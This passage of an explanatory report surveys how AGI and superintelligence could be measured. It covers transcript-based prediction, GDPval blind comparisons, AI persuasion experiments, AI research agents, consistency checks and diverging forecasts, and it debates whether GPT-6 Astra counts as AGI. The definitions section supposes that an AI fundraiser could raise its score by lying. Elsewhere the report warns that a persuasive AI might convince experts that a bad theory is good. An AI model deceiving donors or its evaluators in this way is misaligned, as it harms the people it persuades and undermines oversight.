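The researchers simulated saturation using past models. They grouped the models by half-year of release and used each group to make predictions about the next. They counted a question as easy if the three best models in the earlier group all got it right, and as hard otherwise. For the easy questions, they kept only transcripts that ended in a correct answer. A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote while solving a question, including its reasoning and its use of tools.

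The researchers aimed to predict each new model's ability on the hard questions from its transcripts on the easy ones. They measured that ability with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers at the same time. They tested 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity.

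They compared four methods with a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier group:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 |
| Simple features, such as length and style | 0.86 |
| Numerical summaries of the text (embeddings) | 1.01 |
| A language model scores one transcript at a time | 1.01 |
| A language model compares two transcripts (pairwise judging) | 0.26 |

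Pairwise judging had an error about 5.3 times smaller than the baseline's, and it was the only method that clearly beat the baseline when the researchers combined all four fields. The transcripts must therefore contain information about ability that is missing from the saturated scores.

The improvement looks larger than it is because the errors are squared. The typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that new models are no better than the average older one. Simply extending the recent trend would probably have beaten it.

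Pairwise judging worked best in programming and cybersecurity, where models take many steps and use tools. In science and mathematics, its advantage over the baseline was not statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the test on earlier periods in those two fields, the method did not beat the baseline in four cases out of ten.

When the researchers removed the models' reasoning from the transcripts, the error roughly tripled or quadrupled in every field except mathematics. This is a practical problem because companies usually hide their best models' reasoning. In programming, pairwise judging without the reasoning still beat the baseline for all six commercial models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

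The method failed badly on the first reasoning models in early 2025. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they were much better at mathematics than earlier models. In mathematics, the method's mean squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models of that period but 6.20 for the five reasoning models, whose ability it underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Removing the reasoning from their transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37, so the extra text explained only part of the error.

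Pairwise judging handled models more capable than any in the earlier group, as long as they worked in a similar way. It failed when a new kind of model changed how a solution's appearance related to the capability of the model that wrote it. A tester who used it to look for the first ASI could therefore miss a system that was superior because it thought in a new way.

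## Tasks with no agreed right answer

The researchers who tested pairwise judging could tell when it failed because every hard question had a known answer. A poem, a fundraising appeal or a research plan has no answer key. The tasks people call subjective fall into at least four kinds, and outperforming humans means something different in each.

| Task | What its value depends on | What outperforming humans could mean |
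|---|---|---|
| Writing a poem | The audience's preference | Readers who don't know who wrote what prefer it to the best human poems |
| Persuading people to donate | A measurable outcome | People give more than they give to the best human fundraisers |
| Choosing a research direction | Expert judgement, which later events can check | Its choices lead to more discoveries than the experts' choices |
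| Writing a letter of condolence | Partly, who wrote it | Perhaps nothing, beyond producing a better draft |

A tester comparing poems has to choose who judges them. Suppose a machine's poem wins 60% of votes against a human poem when the general public judges, but only 25% when published poets do. If a poem's value lies in its readers' preference, neither group is wrong. Anyone claiming that AI writes better poetry than people therefore has to specify both which human writers the AI was compared with and which readers judged.

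Even with a fixed audience, there may be no best poem. Suppose one reader ranks three poems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every poem loses to another. This contest therefore has no task ceiling, unlike noughts and crosses, whose ceiling anyone can find by analysis.

The choice of standard matters as much as the choice of audience. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) applies Morris and colleagues' levels to the image generator DALL-E, which could count as Virtuoso because 99% of people couldn't draw its pictures, or as Emerging because it draws deformed hands, a mistake no human artist would make.

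Letters of condolence pose a different difficulty, because their value can depend on who wrote them. If a friend and a machine write the same letter word for word, the bereaved person will probably value the friend's more, because the friend took the time to think about them. A machine can improve the wording, but that doesn't make the letter come from a friend.

### Blind comparison and GDPval

Testers often evaluate subjective work by blind pairwise comparison. A judge sees a request and two unlabelled pieces of work, then picks the better one or calls a tie. The judge doesn't need an answer key, and can't simply favour the piece made by a human.

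OpenAI researchers applied this method to paid work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and chose 44 well-paid occupations within them that are done mostly on computers, including film editing and social work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and produces a document, spreadsheet or slideshow.

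Other experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's on 220 of these tasks, spending more than an hour on each comparison. Each model produced three versions for every task, and three experts graded each version. The comparisons were not fully blind, because some models had recognizable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives much higher rates for the models of April 2026:

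| Model | Wins or ties against human professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

These rates count a tie as a full success. If two people do equally good work and tie 30% of the time, each wins 35% of the time and "wins or ties" 65% of the time. A model can therefore score slightly above 50% while losing more often than it wins. GPT-5.5's result is still strong, because the human professional's work won outright in only 15.1% of comparisons.

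GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much per word as GPT-5.5 but scored 2.6 points lower. This difference may be due to chance, since its standard error would be about 3.5 points if each of 220 tasks gave a single result. The scores also come from a company comparing its own models with its competitors' on its own test.

OpenAI left GDPval out of its results tables for GPT-6 Astra in September. Artificial Analysis (2026), which uses Elo ratings in its own adaptation of the test, rated Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. By the Elo formula, that gap gives Astra an expected score of about 44% against Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra's lower rating may only reflect less work on each task.

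Even a rate of 100% on GDPval wouldn't show that a model is superintelligent. The human work came from one experienced professional per task, not from the best person in the occupation. Each request also contains all the necessary background, whereas in most jobs people spend part of their time finding out what the client wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the models did worse.

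Patwardhan and colleagues say that a win rate has no upper limit, because testers can replace the human professionals with ever stronger models. Testers could then keep ranking AI systems, but only while the judges can still tell which work is better.

### What 71% agreement means

When two experts compared the same pair of GDPval deliverables, they agreed 71% of the time. To see what this implies, ignore ties and suppose that each judge independently sides with the majority view with the same probability $p$. Two judges agree if both side with the majority or both go against it, so:

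$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71, \qquad p \approx 0.82$$

On these assumptions, someone who always knew the majority view would predict a single judge's verdict correctly 82% of the time, and nobody could do better.

The better piece of work can still win more than 82% of the time. Suppose all judges agree on 42% of the pairs and each effectively tosses a coin on the other 58%. Two judges then agree on $0.42 + 0.58 \times 0.5 = 0.71$ of the pairs, as before, but a clearly better piece wins every vote.

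The agreement rate therefore depends on the works being compared as well as the judges. If two works are nearly equal in quality, even excellent judges will often disagree. Agreement could fall as models' work approaches the quality of professionals' work, and rise again if it becomes much better.

Using more judges reduces the effect of individual taste. If $p$ is 0.82 for every pair, a majority of three judges matches the general view about 91% of the time, and a majority of nine about 99%. But more judges can't correct a bias they all share.

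Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the experts' grading. They report that it agreed with a human expert 66% of the time, five points below the 71% rate at which experts agreed with one another. A grader that always predicted the majority view could agree with individual experts up to 82% of the time, so there is some room to outperform people even at predicting experts' preferences.

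### Votes for presentation

In GDPval, graders based some of their votes on appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder (2025) notes that Claude had a fairly high overall win rate even though it was far behind humans on plain-text tasks.

Patwardhan and colleagues then told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, including how each page looked. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of its slideshows with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by five percentage points, though the underlying model was the same.

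Not all of this is bias, since text running off the page does make a slideshow worse for the client. But a wrong total in a spreadsheet matters more than an untidy layout, and a judge in a hurry may notice only that the spreadsheet is neat.

This risk is greater on public leaderboards. On LMArena, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The votes therefore cover what people actually ask, but many voters can't check the answers. If two models were equally accurate but 60% of voters preferred one for its longer, better-organized answers, that model would lead by about 70 Elo points.

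### Persuasion, where people's actions replace opinion

Persuasion involves subjective choices, such as tone and which argument to use, but its result is measurable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

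| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the statements, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Before the second round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's lead but did not remove it.

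In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

These figures can be roughly compared with the AI Futures Project's margin for superintelligence. The best individual human persuader in the first two experiments shifted opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, and the average canvasser by 6.9. On the simplest reading, an ASI would need to beat the best persuader by twice that 3-point gap, which means a shift of 15.9 points. The AI's shift was 13.9 points, clearly better than everyone tested but not by that margin. The best of 275 persuaders is also probably not the best alive.

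Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The comparison under this limit is more informative about whether AI understands people better than a champion debater does, though an employer might not care whether a fundraiser succeeds through speed or better arguments.

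Most of the effect also faded. After five to ten months, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by humans had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A tester who measured only lasting changes of mind would report that the AI led by 1.5 points instead of more than 5.

### Research, where the result comes later

A research direction is good if it leads to discoveries, but these may take years, so research institutions rely on expert opinion in the meantime. That opinion is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

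These two figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers. If the committees disagree on 25 papers, each must have accepted about 12 that the other rejected, which is half its list. Agreement on 75% of papers is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each picked 25 papers at random would agree on about 62.5%, mostly by rejecting the same ones.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. They asked researchers who had written those submissions, rather than busy strangers, to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to powerful computers for experiments.

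The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned these hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one author called "a huge leap".

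The graders may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Bias is unlikely to explain all of their criticism, since they pointed to specific faults, many of which AI reviewers had also found. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. Still, two papers are a small sample, and companies have since released stronger models.

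The agents could also ask a separate AI reviewer to assess their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing whether the reviewer recognizes good research would require giving it good papers too.

These grades also don't show how the agents' choices would have worked out. To find out, an institution could fund some research directions chosen by AI and some chosen by experts, then compare the discoveries several years later. This would be slow and expensive, but it could show that an AI was right when the experts thought it was wrong.

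### Work that the judges can't recognize as better

Experts have rejected good ideas before. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists did not accept the idea until the 1960s. If a superintelligence had submitted the same theory in 1930, a panel of leading geologists would probably have preferred a conventional paper.

Judges' understanding can also set a ceiling on a test, because they may approve two works without seeing how far apart they are in quality. A beginner may be unable to tell which of two grandmasters' moves is stronger, and would then choose each about half the time, whether the better move is slightly better or far better.

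The ceiling set by human judges is usually higher than what they could produce themselves. Many people who can't compose music can tell a great symphony from a dull one. Nobody knows how far this ability extends beyond the best human work, because judges have had little work better than that to practise on.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, approach the problem through what an observer can learn. They call a system open-ended for a particular observer if its output is both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the system's output number $T$ after studying the first $t$ outputs, and let $\mathbb{E}$ mean the average over chance. The two conditions are:

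$$\text{Novel: for all } t < T \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnable: for all } t < t' < T, \quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

For any fixed amount of study, there is always a later output that is harder to predict, but more study makes each later output easier to predict. Suppose an engineering student has studied ten of a machine's aircraft designs. The designs are novel to her if the fortieth would surprise her more than the twentieth, and they are also learnable if studying thirty designs instead of ten would make the fortieth less surprising.

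The answer depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues point out that a mouse can't learn anything from the aircraft designs, while an alien who knows far more about aircraft might find nothing new in them. A television showing random static fails for every observer, because once viewers know that it is random, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones.

AlphaGo is their clearest example of a system that passes, though only within Go. During training it kept finding strategies that professionals would not have expected, and people who studied its games did better against it. They had a reason to study its strange moves because AlphaGo won games with them.

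Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, since it has to go beyond what people already know. Of the two requirements for open-endedness, novelty does seem necessary for superhuman intelligence, but learnability is more doubtful. They accept that a system whose work became too complex for people to follow would stop being open-ended for human observers, yet it would hardly become less intelligent. Learnability therefore seems necessary for people to use and supervise a superintelligence, but not for a system to be superintelligent.

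The definition also doesn't measure quality directly. A machine that produced ever stranger chairs could meet it even if nobody could sit on them, as long as people who studied the earlier chairs could learn to predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose which features matter when measuring the prediction error, so the result still depends on the observer's preferences.

A tester could use learnability in practice by asking experts to compare an AI's work with another work, letting the AI explain its own, and then asking the experts to compare them again. If a superhuman theory is learnable, the experts should come to see its merits. The danger, as the persuasion experiments show, is that an AI that out-argues world champions might also convince experts that a bad theory is good, so the tester would need someone else to check the explanation.

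### Consistency checks

Judges who don't know the right answer can sometimes prove that a system is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for sets of answers that can't all be correct. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40% for the group stage, judges can tell before the tournament that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

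Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference, so the rating shouldn't change. In a sample of 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions. Even a beginner could see that these ratings were inconsistent. When the researchers searched deliberately for failures, they found up to nine times as many.

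A system can pass these checks and still be wrong. A program that rated every chess position as a draw would pass every rotation test and be useless. Consistency checks therefore can't establish superhuman ability. Inconsistencies count against a claim of superhuman ability but don't disprove it, since Leela has them and still beats every human.

Consistency checks also work for some matters of judgement. People disagree about when a court should grant bail, but most would accept that an extra crime on a suspect's record shouldn't make bail more likely. GPT-3.5 sometimes broke this rule. There are hardly any such rules for poems, because liking one sonnet doesn't commit a reader to liking another. But a tester can still check the judges, for example by showing them the same two poems in the opposite order to see whether their preference changes.

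### Three ways to write the definition

Excluding tasks with no agreed right answer from a definition of AGI or ASI would make testing easier, but it would leave out too much. GDPval's graders considered style and structure as well as accuracy when they judged ordinary professional work, so a strict exclusion would remove parts of many office jobs. A system could then count as superintelligent even if it couldn't write a good speech or design a usable building. Developers would also have a reason to call any task their system failed "subjective".

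Excluding a task makes more sense when its value depends on who did it. A tester can identify such tasks by revealing who did the work and seeing whether people's opinion of it changes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive. A letter of condolence, however, would probably lose much of its value with such a label. A definition that requires "nearly all" tasks can leave out a few such tasks without much loss.

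Another option is to accept experts' preferences in blind comparisons. GDPval shows that this is practical for a wide range of work, and disagreement between judges isn't a serious obstacle if there are enough judges. The main objection is that experts may fail to recognize work that is better than anything they know. This limitation is acceptable for a definition of AGI, which requires only work that matches good human work, and experts have seen that before. The objection is much more serious for ASI, since the best work might lose votes because it is unfamiliar.

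Counting only outcomes avoids this problem, because the money a fundraiser brings in can be measured. OpenAI has used a "market-based" test called SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance programming projects with their real payouts. But scoring by outcomes can reward the wrong behaviour. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. An AI fundraiser could therefore improve its score by lying. Outcomes also depend on things besides skill, so a mediocre poem with a large advertising budget may outsell a great one.

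A definition could use different rules for different tasks. It could score fundraising by donations, provided that independent checkers confirm the fundraiser's claims, score poems by having a chosen audience compare them unlabelled, and leave out letters of condolence. This seems better than applying one rule to every task, but someone would still have to choose the audience, the outcomes and the exceptions, and testers who chose differently could reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

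## How the choice of definition changes forecasts and verdicts

Forecasters who define AGI differently can give dates decades apart even when they agree about how fast AI will improve.

### Dates for different events

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median date for the "first weakly general AI system" is September 2027, and the median for the "first general AI system" is November 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and got a median of 2050. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, got medians of both 2047 and 2116 from a single survey in 2023. These are dates for five different events:

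| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics test, and explores an Atari game | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a longer Turing test, an exam in many subjects and a programming test, and assembles a model car | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
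| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so it is earlier than an unconditional median would be. The experts' median probability that AGI would arrive before 2100 was 80%. If we treat the panel as one forecaster, half of that 80% falls before 2050, so the overall chance of AGI by then is 40%.

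The Metaculus medians are not very stable either. A version of the list from July 2026 gave August 2028 and October 2032, which differ from the medians above by one or two years. The type of average also matters. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria of the second Metaculus question but has an expected year of 2036. An expected year is a mean, which a few very late forecasts can raise a lot. If three people forecast 2029, 2031 and 2060, their median is 2031 and their mean is 2040.

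Some of the forecasts are hard to reconcile. Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general one. Adding this to their median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before their median date for general AI. Adding medians is a rough method, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But superintelligence could come first, because a system could be brilliant at every kind of thinking before anyone had built a robot that could assemble the model car.

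A small group of Metaculus forecasters also expects the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. One of the definitions METR lists sets the threshold at 10% growth. If the forecasters are right, AGI may still not have arrived by that definition five years after it arrives by theirs.

### One survey, two answers

AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows the effect of wording most clearly, because the same survey asked when machines would be able to do every task and when they would be able to do every occupation, whether or not anyone chose to use them. An occupation is made up of tasks, and combining those tasks is itself a task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

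The questions led up to these dates differently. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined an especially difficult job will probably give a late date for all occupations. "Every task" is more abstract, so people may have thought of typical tasks instead of the hardest ones. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show which date better reflects what the researchers believed.

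AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, with a median of 2042. That is five years earlier than 2047 and 74 years earlier than 2116, so comparing it with the wrong date could make a small change of opinion look enormous.

### What would settle the Metaculus questions

Metaculus needs questions it can eventually close, so it defines each kind of AI by a fixed list of tests. An early version of its question about weakly general AI, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used four tests that a typical college-educated person should pass easily. Metaculus later renamed the question but kept almost the same tests, so an event it once called AGI is now called only "weakly general AI".

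One of the four is a Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. It must be the kind of test a machine had to pass to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a discontinued competition. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the judges in the 2018 final questioned each pair for 25 minutes, and a machine had to fool half the judges to win silver.

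In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations in which it had been told to adopt a humanlike persona. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish version of the test, judges identified the machine in 17 games, got it wrong in 16 and were undecided in three. This is close to chance, but with so few games, judges who could identify the machine 60% of the time would still do this badly about one time in five.

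Judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they took the real person for one, but this doesn't mean that it was more capable than people. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a machine that knows the exact population of Norway will sound less human than one that has no idea. A Turing test penalizes a system for visibly outperforming people, so it is a poor guide to how far a system exceeds human level.

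The language test uses Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big." The system has to work out what the pronoun refers to and score 90%. In the mathematics test, the system is given images of pages from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and has to reach the 75th percentile of students.

The early version of the question allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, so a pass was some evidence that the system could learn from little experience. The current version has no such limit. A company can train a model on every SAT exam ever published, so the test now measures only performance.

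The last test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984. The system has to learn the game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms of the first level in less than 100 hours of play. In March 2026, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* reported a tally by the business professor Ethan Mollick in which this was the only test not yet passed. Mollick credited the other three to three different models, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but Metaculus requires one system to pass all four.

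Specialized programs can explore the whole level, but usually not within the limit. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that the exploration method Go-Explore reached the last room in 62% of runs, after a median of 42 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 194 hours of play, almost twice the limit. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player can finish the level after visiting only 15 of the 24 rooms, so an excellent player who headed straight for the exit would fail the test.

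Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it could learn a game like this, but doesn't prove it, because nothing in ARC-AGI-3 moves until the player acts. The forecast therefore depends partly on when someone tests a model on an old game and recreates a discontinued competition, which may help explain why it has moved later while the models have improved. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027 at the end of August 2025 and later moved to September 2027.

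The question about general AI has harder tests, but each of them still leaves a lot out:

| Test | What a system could pass without |
|---|---|
| A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine | Remembering the conversation the next day |
| Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions | Being able to do most other physical work |
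| A question-and-answer exam in many subjects, with an average of 90% and at least 75% in each | Being able to learn a subject that isn't in the exam |
| At least 90% on interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each | Being able to maintain a large program for years |

None of the eight tests requires a system to remember anything for a week. A model with no long-term memory, such as GPT-5, which scored zero for storing memories, could in principle pass them all. A developer can also train a system on fixed tests until its scores saturate, which is much easier than giving it every ability the tests are meant to measure. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the general AI question would be settled by a system that the market's creator wouldn't call AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the figure reflects little more than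 a few people's opinions.

A capable system can also fail these tests. A model that always admits to being an AI would fail both Turing tests, and one without a robot body couldn't build the car, even if it could do every office job.

Metaculus can also close the general AI question if developers make a credible statement that their system meets the criteria. A company president's belief that AGI has arrived wouldn't be enough unless he also said the system had passed the four tests.

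### The claim that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They don't require a system to think as people do. Nor do they require it to be perfect or to master every subject, since no individual person meets that standard. This is a good objection to definitions that nearly everyone fails, but it is a less convincing objection to requiring long-term memory, since almost everyone can remember what they worked on last week.

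Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the same claim with an easier test. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had in mind an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In the same article, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, puts progress toward AGI at "70 to 80%".

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that it had reached AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports that Sam Altman,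 OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while saying that it was "sort of" here.

The newsletter Tech Trenches reports that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were previously due to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI, but since April 2026 have been set to run through 2030 whatever its technology can do. OpenAI may still gain from claiming to have reached AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

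The consultancy Forrester also says that AGI has arrived, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester had published its definition 13 months earlier, so it is hard to accuse it of inventing one to suit Astra. But that definition covers AI that is effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which Morris and colleagues would call narrow.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, disagrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls Astra impressive and is pleased that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, as he has long argued AI should. He thinks the main unknown is how robust this ability is, and expects many failures on open-ended tasks. He has also published a ten-point definition of AGI and says Astra meets only one or two of its points, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang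 declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

### Astra by three definitions

The evidence about Astra is strongest for speed of learning and much weaker for breadth and economic value.

| Definition | Measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | Moves needed to learn unfamiliar puzzle games | Speed at learning most other skills, and how long it keeps them |
| Breadth | Scores in mathematics, programming, computer use and several other fields | Performance across a full list of human abilities |
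| Economic value | Success on several sets of office and computer tasks | Performance against people in most kinds of paid work |

In ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed about half as many moves as the median tested person when it could keep its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize also describes a test in which an added harness let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for fighting guards, then a model of how patrols moved. This is better evidence of learning than a final score, because each addition extended what Astra already knew about the game. But the knowledge was in files, and the test didn't show whether Astra could use it in a different job a month later. Under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which covers any skill a human can acquire, the result is promising but far from sufficient.

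Hendrycks and colleagues have the most detailed scorecard for breadth, but as of August it had no totals for models newer than GPT-5. Results from separate tests are mixed. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW. On OpenAI's internal test, the rate was 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI had not published even the number of questions in that test, so outsiders can't tell why the figures differ so much.

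Artificial Analysis also gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra and Fable 5.1 soon tied on a harder version of the index. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its general ability would therefore have trouble explaining why Fable 5.1 isn't AGI too. Brockman partly conceded this when he said, according to Business Today, that the AGI era could have begun with "this model, the last one, or the next one".

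The economic definition, from OpenAI's charter, also requires autonomy. Business Standard reports OpenAI's own results for Astra on three tests. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for Sol. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

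These figures show progress towards autonomy, but none of them compares Astra with people. A score of 72.6% could be better or worse than a typical office worker's. The 41.4% is a more serious problem for the claim of autonomy, because an employer who can't tell which workflows have failed has to check them all. GDPval compares models with professionals, but OpenAI left it out of its results for Astra. The claim that Astra is AGI under the charter's definition is unproven.

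### What the two sides disagree about

Forrester and Marcus disagree more about what AGI requires than about what Astra can do. Forrester accepts that today's models don't adapt to a user's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague would, but it still calls them AGI. Anyone who follows Sutskever or Sutton would say that models with these limits fail the main requirement for AGI.

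To make the disagreement more precise, an employer could give Astra and several new employees the same job for three months, with no engineer retraining the model. If Astra's mistakes became less common as quickly as the employees' did, and stayed rare after a break, the objection about learning would be much weaker. If Astra was still making its first-week mistakes in the third month, people who call it AGI would have to accept that an AGI can be unable to learn a job.

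People also disagree about how to judge systems with uneven skills. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but judges that no system could yet turn a one-paragraph request into a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as one of the best. Walsh was sure that an eight-year-old could beat Astra at some trivial task. He is probably right, but a long enough search will find simple things that any mind gets wrong. For example, people misjudge the lengths of lines in optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence.

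A fairer test would draw everyday tasks at random before anyone knew which ones Astra found difficult. A system that failed 1% of such tasks would complete all 300 in a sample of that size only about one time in 20. If Astra completed all 300, that would therefore be good evidence against Walsh's view that the failures matter. If it failed 30, Brockman would find the failures hard to dismiss.

Testers have to choose which people to compare Astra with, and no experiment can settle that choice. Chen and colleagues use what an individual person can do as their standard, while the Forecasting Research Institute requires AI to beat 90% of professionals in every occupation it covers. A system could be far above the first standard and far below the second. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, similarly complains in Information Age that OpenAI's phrase "generally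 smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans or at what. Testers could report results against several groups, so that people who seem to disagree about Astra could see whether they disagree only about the comparison group.

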